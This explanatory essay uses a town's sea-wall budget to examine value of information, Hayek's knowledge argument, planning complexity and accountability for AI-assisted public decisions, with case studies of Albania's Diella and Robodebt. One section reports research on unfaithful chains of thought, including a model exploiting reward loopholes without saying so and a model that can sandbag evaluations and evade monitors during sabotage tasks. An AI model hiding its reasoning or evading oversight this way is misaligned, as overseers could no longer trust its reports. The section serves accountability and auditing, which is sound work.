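Even a system that knew exactly what every resident wanted would need to know how likely a storm surge is before it could choose between the wall and the drains. If $p$ is the probability of a surge, the wall's total is $4{,}000p+320$. The drains score 2,480 with or without a surge, so the wall is better only if $p$ is above 0.54. The town's estimate is just below that, at 0.5.

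### What a forecast is worth

Suppose an oceanographer could study the harbour and find the right probability, which is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. Without the study, the town has to act on the average, 0.5, so it lays drains, which score 2,480. With the study, it still lays drains if the probability is 0.3, but if the probability is 0.7 it builds the wall, which scores 3,120. The average of 2,480 and 3,120 is 2,800. That is 320 more than without the study, so the study is worth £32,000.

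In general, if $y$ is what an investigation finds and $U(a)$ is the total for option $a$, the value of the information is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

Information has value only if some possible finding would change the choice. Even a very careful study would be worth nothing to the town if it could only move the estimate to 0.47 or 0.53, because the town would lay drains either way. A perfect forecast would raise the expected total by 920, to 3,400, so no research into the surge can be worth more than 920.

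The town could also wait one winter to see whether a surge comes. If the same probability applies every year, a surge would raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.58, enough to justify the wall. On this calculation, waiting is worth 80, a quarter of the value of the study, and the town would have no new protection that winter.

The value of a forecast also depends on how much weight the council gives different people. With a weight of 1.2 on harbour residents, the wall is the better choice at any probability above about 0.47, and the study is worth 400 instead of 320. The council therefore can't decide how much to spend on research until it has settled the weights.

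### Hayek's argument

An oceanographer can write down what the study found and send it to the system. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that people can't pass on a great deal of useful knowledge this way. He said the information needed to find the best use of a society's resources is scattered among separate people in fragments that often contradict each other, and no one ever has all of it. He granted that if one mind did, finding that use would be a matter of pure logic.

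Hayek accepted that a well-chosen group of experts might hold the best scientific knowledge, although somebody would still have to choose them. But he thought people had forgotten another kind, the knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". One person knows that a machine is standing idle, another that a warehouse has stock to spare. A shipper makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half empty. Almost everyone knows something of this sort that others don't, and can put it to use only by making the decision themselves or willingly helping whoever does.

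This knowledge also goes out of date. Hayek argued that economic problems arise only because things change. National totals look steady because people constantly adjust to small disruptions, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. Officials who compile statistics also have to group together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision. In the town, a register of cellars would count one with a working pump and one with a broken pump as the same.

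Some of this knowledge can't be put into words. Later readers of Hayek's essay called it "tacit", a word the essay doesn't use, drawing on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that we know more than we can tell. A harbourmaster may sense from the swell that the lower quay will flood tonight but be unable to explain how.

Hayek concluded that people on the spot should make the decisions that depend on local knowledge. They still need to know how their choices fit with everyone else's, and he thought they could learn this from prices. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users buy less, though hardly any of them know about the mine. His argument is about how knowledge reaches the people who need it, so faster calculation answers only a small part of it.

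For the flood budget, his diagnosis is more useful than his remedy. A sea wall protects every house behind it whether or not the owner has paid, so no market price can reveal what the wall is worth to the town. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, identifies the same problem in software companies, where ethically relevant knowledge is dispersed and no price system brings it together. In one example, a data engineer at an insurer knows that a routine address-processing step feeds the demographic make-up of neighbourhoods into risk scores, but sees this as a technical detail and not a question of fairness. If an engineer does raise such a concern, colleagues may discount it as outside an engineer's expertise. Similarly, a town engineer might know that the valley's pumps cut out in heavy rain but record it under maintenance, where a system studying flood options would never look.

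### Whether computers solve the problem

Hayek was taking part in the socialist calculation debate. Ludwig von Mises had argued in 1920 that without private ownership of the means of production there would be no market prices for capital goods, so a planner couldn't compare ways of using them. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand.

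In a later essay, *The Computer and the Market*, Lange thought Hayek and Lionel Robbins had become much easier to answer. They had said that nobody could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations involved. He now replied "so what's the trouble?", since a computer could solve them in less than a second. He described the market as an old calculating device that works slowly, overshoots and sometimes never settles.

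Lange was right about the calculation itself. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) solved the core equations for a simulated production network with 2,600 nodes in about eight milliseconds. But somebody has to supply the numbers in the equations, such as how much of each good people would buy at each price and what every factory needs to make it. Lange's computer starts from these numbers, though Hayek had said in 1945 that treating them as given assumes the problem away.

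Lange also saw limits to his proposal. He expected some economic processes to be too complex for any computer, and he thought planners would have to check their forecasts for consumer goods against what people bought. His argument about long-term investment applies better to the flood budget. Current prices reflect current conditions, which a large investment changes. House prices at the harbour, for example, reflect life without a wall. Lange therefore wanted planners to set a long-term goal and calculate future prices from it.

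Planning becomes much harder to compute when the facts are uncertain and one decision follows another. Computer scientists describe this as a Markov decision process, in which the planner acts at each step and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action. If the planner can always see the current state, known methods find the best plan in time that grows moderately with the size of the problem. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the planner sees only partial signs of the state. This means a fast method that always works is even less likely to exist than one for the famously hard NP-complete problems.

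The difficulty comes from the number of situations the plan has to cover. Suppose a tide gauge gives one reading a year, high or low, for 40 years. That makes more than a trillion possible sequences, and the right action may differ between them. If the danger stayed constant, only the number of high readings would matter, which would leave 41 cases. But if the seabed shifts or the climate warms, recent readings are better evidence of the current danger than old ones, so the order of the readings matters too.

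Accepting a slightly worse plan doesn't always help. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, a fast method probably can't guarantee a plan within any fixed distance of the best. For problems with no end date, *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* cites a 1999 proof that no algorithm can always determine whether a good enough plan exists.

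Dividing the work among several decision-makers makes the mathematical problem even harder. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies agents who share a goal but each see only part of the situation. It proves that even for a small number of agents, no method can find the best joint plan in polynomial time in every case. Opponents of central planning therefore can't rely on complexity theory alone, though this result isn't evidence against markets, which don't try to find the best joint plan. All these results concern the worst case. The town could choose among its three options with a pocket calculator, but would need more than that to write an optimal 40-year maintenance plan.

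### Turning local knowledge into data

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI undermines Hayek's conclusion by turning local knowledge into data that can be moved and by letting one decision-maker process far more of that data. They model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. All three put effort into the business and then bargain over the proceeds. Contracts can't specify the effort in advance, so how hard each party works depends on how much of the proceeds it expects to keep. Owning a café strengthens a party's bargaining position.

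Two numbers determine who should own the cafés. The coordination multiplier, $\lambda$, is how much more productive effort becomes when headquarters directs the cafés together. Local autonomy, $\alpha$, is the share of the productivity of a manager's effort that would remain if the manager ran a café without headquarters. Leaving out terms that are the same either way, a manager's incentive to work is proportional to $\lambda/6$ if headquarters owns both cafés, and to $1/6+\alpha/2$ if the managers own them. Headquarters always has at least as much incentive when it is the owner. Central ownership is therefore certain to be better if

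$$\lambda>1+3\alpha.$$

If a manager working alone would keep 20% of that productivity, coordination has to make effort at least 1.6 times as productive. Central ownership can still be better when the condition fails, but the model no longer guarantees it.

Next they add Hayek's idea of local knowledge. Suppose a café is useless without knowledge of the neighbourhood that only its manager has. Headquarters then gains nothing in the bargaining from owning a second café unless that café's manager also takes part. The benefit of coordination therefore no longer affects the comparison, and the managers should own the cafés. If AI can record what a manager knows and pass it on with the café, the original condition applies again.

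Processing capacity enters in a version with $N$ managers, in which headquarters can handle only $K$ of the cafés. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to be better when

$$\lambda>\frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\alpha\right).$$

With ten cafés and $\alpha=0.2$, a headquarters that can handle only two cafés needs a multiplier above 6.2. If AI lets it handle all ten, a multiplier of 1.24 is enough.

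The model is about effort and doesn't test whether headquarters makes better decisions. It also assumes that the parties share a pot of money, so any gain can in principle benefit all of them. The harbour authority and the drainage board could fit this assumption if they were arguing over staff and pumps, but people at the harbour and on the hill want different things from the flood budget.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence that control is moving to the centre. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third. These examples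 show that computers can replace some local judgement. But they predate modern AI and involve companies that know what their goods are worth because customers pay for them. Walmart can learn from its sales that a neighbourhood likes peppermint ice cream, but the town has no sales data to show how much its residents value a sea wall.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's list of exceptions includes decisions that need an immediate local response, decisions that the law or public feeling reserves for people, and rare cases with little data. The last exception matters for floods. If a dangerous surge came once in 50 years on average, a century of records would contain about two, so even a perfect reader of those records would know little about the next one. They expect such exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, but think local decisions may do better in periods of turbulence.

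### Objections to the model

In his published comment *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb argues that the same technology could move power away from headquarters. Headquarters also has tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, and AI could make it available to the managers. One person with AI might do work that used to need a department. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals using AI matched the performance of teams without it. And if AI spreads as quickly as personal computers and the internet did, headquarters won't be the only part of the company that has it.

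In effect, he argues that AI may raise $\alpha$ as well as $\lambda$. If a manager working alone could keep 60% of the productivity instead of 20%, the multiplier needed for central ownership would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge can flow outwards but expect coordination to matter more where local decisions depend heavily on one another. Neither side has measured $\alpha$ or $\lambda$, so they disagree about forecasts. Goldfarb also questions whether a model of one firm can support conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

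Writers who follow Hayek have objected more fundamentally. The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *AI won't fix central planning* names Brynjolfsson and Hitzig among its targets. It describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. Somebody could record the meeting and train a model on it, but deciding what to record would require the judgement they hoped to replace. The essay concedes that self-driving cars have already mastered a skill Polanyi thought no instruction could replace, but argues that driving is much less ambiguous than dealing with people. That may be true, but it is a claim about the limits of current AI and could become outdated.

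A better argument in the essay is that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts. Sony's market research found no demand for a portable tape player that couldn't record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. People came to want it partly because it existed, so a perfect record of their earlier preferences wouldn't have predicted its success. In a market, many people can test hunches like this at their own expense. But a town can build only one sea wall, so leaving that decision to individuals wouldn't produce a similar series of trials.

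The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) reports a related argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that AI can't predict a coin flip, because doing so would require measuring too many variables too precisely, and that systems whose parts influence one another are even harder to predict. The coin flip is a weak objection to a central decision-maker, which can choose well without certainty if its probabilities are accurate. Interacting parts are a more serious problem for the town. If a wall encourages people to build houses behind it, the damage from a later flood depends on how residents react to the decision to build the wall.

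The Montreal Economic Institute's *No matter how good AI gets, it won't beat markets* rejects the idea that an economy is a computational problem. That is a reason to doubt that one system could run an economy, but much less of a reason to keep AI out of a flood budget, which a public body would have to decide centrally anyway. A reader's comment under the Cosmos Institute essay likewise pointed out that arguments against total planning don't rule out a society far more centralised than today's.

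### A planner that won in simulation

Fernández Salguero tried to compare planning and markets directly, in 15 simulated economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms each. The planner saw demand with an average error of about 3%, worked out how much every sector had to produce, and gave priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms adjusted output and prices over ten rounds. An enhanced "meta-market" also had smoother prices and more backup supply. A separate program scored each result by adding up 11 kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, pollution and violations of rights, using 25 sets of weights.

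| Average loss (lower is better) | Planner | Enhanced market | Ordinary market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training economies | 0.102 | 0.268 | 0.307 |
| Five test economies | 0.110 | 0.270 | 0.313 |

The planner beat the enhanced market in every economy and with every set of weights. It also won in 100 additional economies. A search program then looked for conditions, such as cyberattacks or corrupt officials, that would make the planner lose. It found none, but it took only 18 steps through ten kinds of disruption, so it could easily have missed some.

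The paper then lists the ways in which the design favoured the planner, and they are serious enough to explain much of the result.

| Feature of the simulation | How it helped the planner |
|---|---|
| Only the planner used the data on which sectors supply one another | It could allow for shortages spreading between sectors |
| In a typical economy, 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm, and no new firms could enter | It could supply sectors where the market had no producers |
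| The planner tried to meet at least 94% of demand for essential goods | The scoring penalised shortages of essential goods |
| The planner's violations of rights were always zero | It couldn't lose points for them |
| The planner received an average of hidden local information | It got the knowledge that Hayek thought hardest to collect |
| Four of the five types of test economy also appeared in training | It hardly met anything new |

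The market's firms could produce goods without buying any materials, which may have helped the market. But the missing firms alone make the comparison hard to interpret. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8% of essential demand unmet and the ordinary market left 78%. Only the planner had a rule for protecting essential supplies, although real market economies use strategic reserves and rationing. Fernández Salguero concludes that the result verifies the software but doesn't show that planning works better.

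The simulation also found that people would lose, on average, by exaggerating their needs. But it assumed an incorruptible audit that already had a good estimate of each person's true need. This audit detected 91% of the exaggerations. The simulation also assumed that the planner's errors about demand were random, whereas Fernández Salguero notes that in real life a local office may overstate need and a firm may hide spare capacity.

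### When an indicator starts to steer decisions

People change their behaviour when they know what a decision-maker is measuring. Economists call the result Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

Suppose the town can't afford the oceanographer and instead counts calls from harbour residents reporting flooding. In the past, the count was high in 90% of cases where the surge probability was 0.7 and in 10% of cases where it was 0.3. A high count would raise the town's estimate of the surge probability from 0.5 to 0.66, and the wall would be the best choice. Used this way, the count is worth 240.

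Once residents learn that calling can get them a wall, they start reporting every puddle. Even if all their reports are true, high call counts become common where the danger is low, so a high count gives the town weaker evidence of danger.

| How often the count is high when the surge probability is 0.3 | Surge probability after a high count | Value of the count if the system still trusts it |
|---|---|---|
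| 10% | 0.66 | 240 |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.50 | −144 |

In the last row, the calls contain no information about the sea. A system that noticed the change would lose nothing by ignoring them. One that kept interpreting them the old way would build the wall 90% of the time and do worse than if it had never counted calls. The council could detect the change by comparing the calls with tide-gauge readings, which residents can't easily influence. Keeping the indicator secret would discourage extra calls, but then residents couldn't check the grounds for the decision.

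Indicators can mislead even when nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose the system estimates the value of 20 projects that are each actually worth 2,000, and its typical error is 200. The highest estimate will on average be about 2,370. The system tends to choose the project it has overestimated most, because it picks the one that looks best. A second, independent estimate of the chosen project would reveal the overestimate.

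A forecast can also change what it predicts. If the system announces that a surge is likely, harbour residents may buy flood doors and move their furniture upstairs. Suppose this halves the damage, so the wall is worth only 10 to each of them in a surge. The wall would then score at most 2,320, even if a surge were certain, so drains would always be better.

Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets* applies this argument to whole economies. Entrepreneurs who expect the state to seize their businesses invest less or leave, while consumers hoard or barter, so the planner's data become unreliable. The essay says that after the fall of socialism, meaningful prices returned only once governments had restored private exchange and budget discipline. But private decision-makers face the problem too. Fernández Salguero points out that markets can hide information and invite manipulation. A single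 system makes the damage greater mainly because everyone can game the same indicator.

### When people disagree about the facts

Some disagreements about the facts will remain after all this work, and they affect what counts as a fair compromise. Harsanyi's theorem gives each person a fixed weight, but it assumes that everyone has the same beliefs. Andrew Critch, in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), worked out what happens when they don't. He looked for plans that nobody could improve for one person without making them worse for another, where each person judges a plan by their own beliefs. Under such a plan, the weights have to change as evidence comes in. If person $i$ starts with weight $w_i$ and gave the evidence $e$ a probability of $P_i(e)$, the new weight is

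$$w_i'=\frac{w_i\,P_i(e)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(e)}.$$

A fair compromise shifts weight towards the person whose prediction came true. Suppose a harbour resident and a hill resident start with equal weights of 0.5. The harbour resident puts the probability of a surge this winter at 0.9, and the hill resident puts it at 0.1. If the surge comes, the harbour resident's weight rises to 0.9 and the hill resident's falls to 0.1, and if it doesn't, the reverse happens.

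Both residents would agree to this beforehand, because each expects to be right. If they had £100,000 to divide next year, an even split would give each £50,000. They could instead agree that the harbour resident gets everything after a surge and the hill resident gets everything otherwise. Each would then expect £90,000. The agreement works like a bet and creates no new money, so at least one of them expects too much. If the true probability of a surge is 0.5, each still gets £50,000 on average but now risks getting nothing.

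The shift can be large. After two surges in a row, with the same forecasts each time, the harbour resident's weight would be almost 0.99. Suppose instead that the whole town uses this rule, everyone starts with equal weight, and valley residents put the probability of a surge at 0.5. After one surge, a harbour resident counts 1.8 times as much as a valley resident, and a hill resident counts a fifth as much as a valley resident. If the town then decided a second flood budget using the benefits in the original table, the wall would score 3,920 and drains 2,416, although the original total favoured drains.

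This is hard to accept as a rule for public decisions. The hill resident made a bad forecast, but a burst drain would do them as much harm as before. People with less education or less time to follow the news may forecast worse, and they would gradually lose their claim on the town's money. Critch's result also assumes people's beliefs are known, so residents might have to report both their beliefs and their preferences honestly.

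The council could keep the weights equal and use a single forecast for everyone. But then residents who disagree with that forecast could point to a bet they would all have preferred. The conflict shrinks if the town shares its evidence before anyone agrees on a plan. If the harbour and hill residents both read the oceanographer's study and accept its estimate of 0.7, a surge won't change their weights.

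## Making someone answer for the decision

Suppose the town's system estimates the wall's expected benefit at 11 for each harbour resident instead of 10, so the town builds the wall. The following winter, a valley resident with a flooded cellar asks the council why the town built it. Before the council can hold anyone accountable, in Bovens's sense, it needs somebody who has to answer for the decision.

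### Naming who answers

The town should decide beforehand who that somebody is, because once a cellar has flooded, everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson analysed this difficulty, the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He rejected always blaming the person at the top, who may have had little knowledge or control, and he rejected blaming the whole organisation, because then no individual has to answer. He preferred to judge each official separately, by asking whether their acts or omissions contributed to the result and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

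In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem. We usually hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it, which requires knowing roughly how it will behave. If a machine keeps learning while it works, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, so Matthias argued that blaming them would be unjust. We can't blame the machine either. He concluded that society must stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

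Using one AI could easily leave the town with both Thompson's problem and Matthias's. The harbour authority, the drainage board and the finance office can no longer blame one another, but the system that replaced them can't resign or pay a fine. Its decision also still depends on many contributors. A company trained the underlying model, a contractor adapted it, a survey firm questioned the residents, an oceanographer estimated the probability of a surge, councillors chose the weights and an official signed the order. If the 11 is wrong, each of them can say that they supplied only one part and couldn't have foreseen what the system would do with it.

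Matthias's gap is narrower than his argument suggests, though. An official who can't predict a particular mistake can still know how often the system makes mistakes. If tests show that it picks the wrong option one time in 20, whoever puts it into service has accepted that rate and can answer for doing so. The same person can answer for the quality of the tests and for any decision to keep using the system after complaints. Compensation doesn't require anyone to be at fault. Many legal systems make the owner of a dangerous animal pay for injuries even if the owner took every care to prevent them. The remaining gap concerns blame. If a well-tested system makes a rare mistake that nobody could have foreseen, it may not be fair to punish anyone.

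The town can deal with many hands by dividing the decision into parts and naming who answers for each one.

| Part of the decision | Who answers for it | What the record needs to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts, and with what weight | The council | The vote and the reasons for it |
| What each option is worth to residents | The survey firm | The answers, how the firm obtained them, and who didn't reply |
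| The probability of a surge | The oceanographer | The data, the method and the margin of error |
| The calculation | The software supplier | The version of the program and all its inputs |
| Acting on the result | A named official | The checks made and any objections |

The named official needs the power to delay or stop the decision. Otherwise the town has only chosen in advance whom to blame.

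### Recording values and facts separately

The harbour's 11 could have come from either of two mistakes. Residents may have exaggerated what the wall would be worth to them in a surge, saying 22 instead of 20, which gives 22 × 0.5 = 11. Or they may have been honest while the oceanographer put the probability of a surge at 0.55 instead of 0.5, which gives 20 × 0.55 = 11. If the record contains only the 11, the council won't know whether to question the survey firm or the oceanographer, or which figure to correct before the next decision.

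A figure can also look correct because two mistakes cancel out. If the system used 25 for the wall's value in a surge and 0.4 for the probability, the result would be 10, and the town would rightly choose drains. If somebody then corrected the probability to 0.5 but couldn't see the other error, the harbour's figure would rise to 12.5, the wall's total would rise to 2,820, and the town would make the worse decision to build the wall.

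The timing of the record matters too. An account written after the flood can leave out whatever turned out to be embarrassing. If the system instead deposits its inputs with an outside auditor before the council acts, the auditor can later run the same program on them and check whether it produces the same choice. This proves that nobody has changed the inputs, but not that they were right.

### Checking without repeating the work

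The council could check whether the inputs were right by questioning every resident and commissioning its own forecast, but it would then be doing the whole job again, and the system would have saved no work.

Interviewing a sample of residents is a reasonable compromise for checking their values. The standard deviation of harbour residents' expected benefits was 4, so at a surge probability of 0.5, the value they place on the wall in a surge has a standard deviation of 8. To tell an average of 20 from an average of 22 with 95% confidence, the council would have to interview about 47 of the 200 residents. The council or its auditor must choose them, because the system could choose residents who agree with it. The interviews test only whether residents still give the same answers, so they won't expose a lie that all 200 have agreed to tell.

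Probabilities are much harder to check against events. The council would need about 380 winters of results to tell a probability of 0.55 from one of 0.5, so it has to examine the method, for example by giving the same tide records to a second oceanographer who hasn't seen the first answer. Two experts who share assumptions may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 47 interviews.

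An auditor who oversees many decisions can recheck some of them at random. Suppose the system makes 100 decisions a year and five are seriously wrong. Rechecking ten gives the auditor a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five. For a 95% chance, the auditor has to recheck 45. Random checks are much more useful for deterring careless suppliers than for finding rare errors.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

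It would be easier to ask the system for its reasons. Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a text in which they work through a problem before answering, and a council might treat this text as a record of how the decision was made. It can do so only if the text is faithful, meaning that it gives the considerations that produced the answer.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model in six environments where it could earn full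 marks through a loophole. It learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in five of the six environments, fewer than 2% of its chains of thought mentioned doing so.

The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that it is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect misbehaviour by reading what the model writes as it reasons. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. The document OpenAI published with the model calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack's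 *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing, so they show what the model can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it infers that the model may be able to evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. But a town can't assume that nobody will tell its system to secretly favour a contractor. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

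Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which send information through the same network layers several times, so a model can do more of its work before it writes anything. The safety experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

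The council can learn more by running an experiment. If the system's stated reason for choosing the wall is the danger from the sea, someone can lower the surge probability from 0.55 to 0.3 and run it again. The wall's total should fall to 1,520, and the system should switch to drains. If it still chooses the wall, danger from the sea wasn't the real reason. The town can also use the language model only to help estimate the benefits and the probability, and have an ordinary program add up the totals and pick the highest. Anyone could then check the choice exactly, and they would have to trust the model only for the figures it supplied.

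### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's AI system Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the government's online portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister for artificial intelligence and promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible", as DW reported. Opposition members of parliament banged on their desks and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Parliament approved Rama's new government on 18 September. In a recorded video shown in the chamber, Diella's avatar promised decisions free of favouritism and corruption.

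Two presidential decrees, dated 12 and 15 September 2025, made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Radio Nacional reports. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) says that nobody was ever named as legally responsible for its decisions. Both reports can be true, because being responsible for running the system need not mean being legally responsible for each decision it makes. A company that loses a contract would need to know who answers for that decision.

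Rama said that Diella had no cousins and so could not favour relatives, according to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*. But the people who run Diella could have relatives and friends to favour. AKSHI, the state's information technology agency, owns the system and reports directly to Rama. In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors placed the agency's director and her deputy under house arrest. The prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, IntelliNews reports, drawing on the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

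By mid-August 2026 the director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies faced charges, and the authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property and cash. But nobody had been indicted, and the inquiry continued. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used the platform itself for wrongdoing. The inquiry therefore doesn't show whether the software is biased, but it does cast doubt on relying on the agency alone for evidence about how Diella behaves.

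It is also unclear whether Diella has decided anything. In September 2026 the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still uncertain almost a year after the appointment. Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, said the project was "still in development", according to ABC Color's account of that investigation. Officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW there was no public evidence that the system made decisions by itself. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but it has not fully explained how Diella will oversee tenders. According to a video message reported in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, Diella has about 20,000 exchanges a day with people who need documents and services. The message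 describes Diella's task in procurement only as contributing to reform.

Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister responsibilities that had no basis in the constitution or the law. The Court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

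Most of the reasons concern whether the Court could hear the case. The Court held that it could not review the disputed provisions as it would review a law, because they were addressed to one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule. It also held that a group made up of a fifth of parliament's members had no standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers, because the group had not identified any power of its own that the decrees infringed. On the claim that Diella did not meet the requirements for ministers, the Court found that the decrees had not made Diella a minister. Diella is a platform for processing procurement data faster, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently.

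The Court also set conditions for any public use of AI, Radio Nacional reports. AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace powers that the law gives to an official. Its use needs a clear legal basis, especially where it affects people's rights. It also needs human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with the data. Responsibility always stays with the body or official to whom the law gives the power, and neither can use technology as an excuse to avoid it.

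In theory, this closes Matthias's gap for Albania, since every decision belongs to some official, whatever software they used. But the Court stated the principle in a case it declined to decide on the merits, about a system with no known decisions to examine. One judge agreed with the result but thought the Court should have stopped once it found that the provisions set no general rule. Two others, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja*, they argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as a minister was not just a matter of image. They have a point about accountability, because if the government tells a losing bidder that "the minister" rejected its offer, the bidder first has to find out which official legally made the decision.

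### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no AI and its method was simple enough for anyone to check, yet it took years for anyone to answer for the hundreds of thousands of decisions it made. From 2016, the government's welfare agency compared people's annual incomes in tax records with the income they had declared each fortnight while claiming benefits. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't supply payslips, a program divided the annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt.

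Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The program would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits, even though every declaration was true. By law, each payment depended on income in that fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt. The agency had removed most of the human checks that used to catch such cases, and it left people to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years before.

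The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, published its *Report* in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal ministers considered in 2015 did not make this clear. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took it to cabinet, had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask an obvious question. Morrison rejected the finding. One department was responsible for welfare policy and another ran the scheme, so the scheme was a clear example of Thompson's problem.

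Two outside bodies examined the scheme in 2017 but did not stop it. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging did not prove a debt. The agency did not challenge those rulings in a higher forum, and the tribunal did not publish decisions made at that level, so the people who won had their debts reconsidered while the agency kept using the method. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, also examined the scheme, but the Commission found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman's office. A council that depends on its AI system for data is in the same position as an investigator who depends on the investigated body for documents.

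The scheme collapsed only when it was challenged in court. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato, a former student, was invalid. In 2021 the court approved a settlement with a much larger group and said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government repaid the roughly A$751 million it had collected and added A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay A$475 million more. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct. Many of these consequences came after the officials concerned had changed jobs or retired.

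### What appeals correct

Carney's rulings show how little individual appeals can achieve when one method produces all the errors. Suppose an agency makes 2,000 wrong decisions. If 10% of the people affected appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, the number of corrected decisions is

$$2{,}000\times 0.10\times 0.80=160.$$

The other 1,840 remain in force. If every appeal succeeded, only 40 more decisions would be corrected, whereas persuading half of the people to appeal would raise the total corrected to 800. Writing clearer letters might therefore help the agency correct many more decisions than appointing better judges would.

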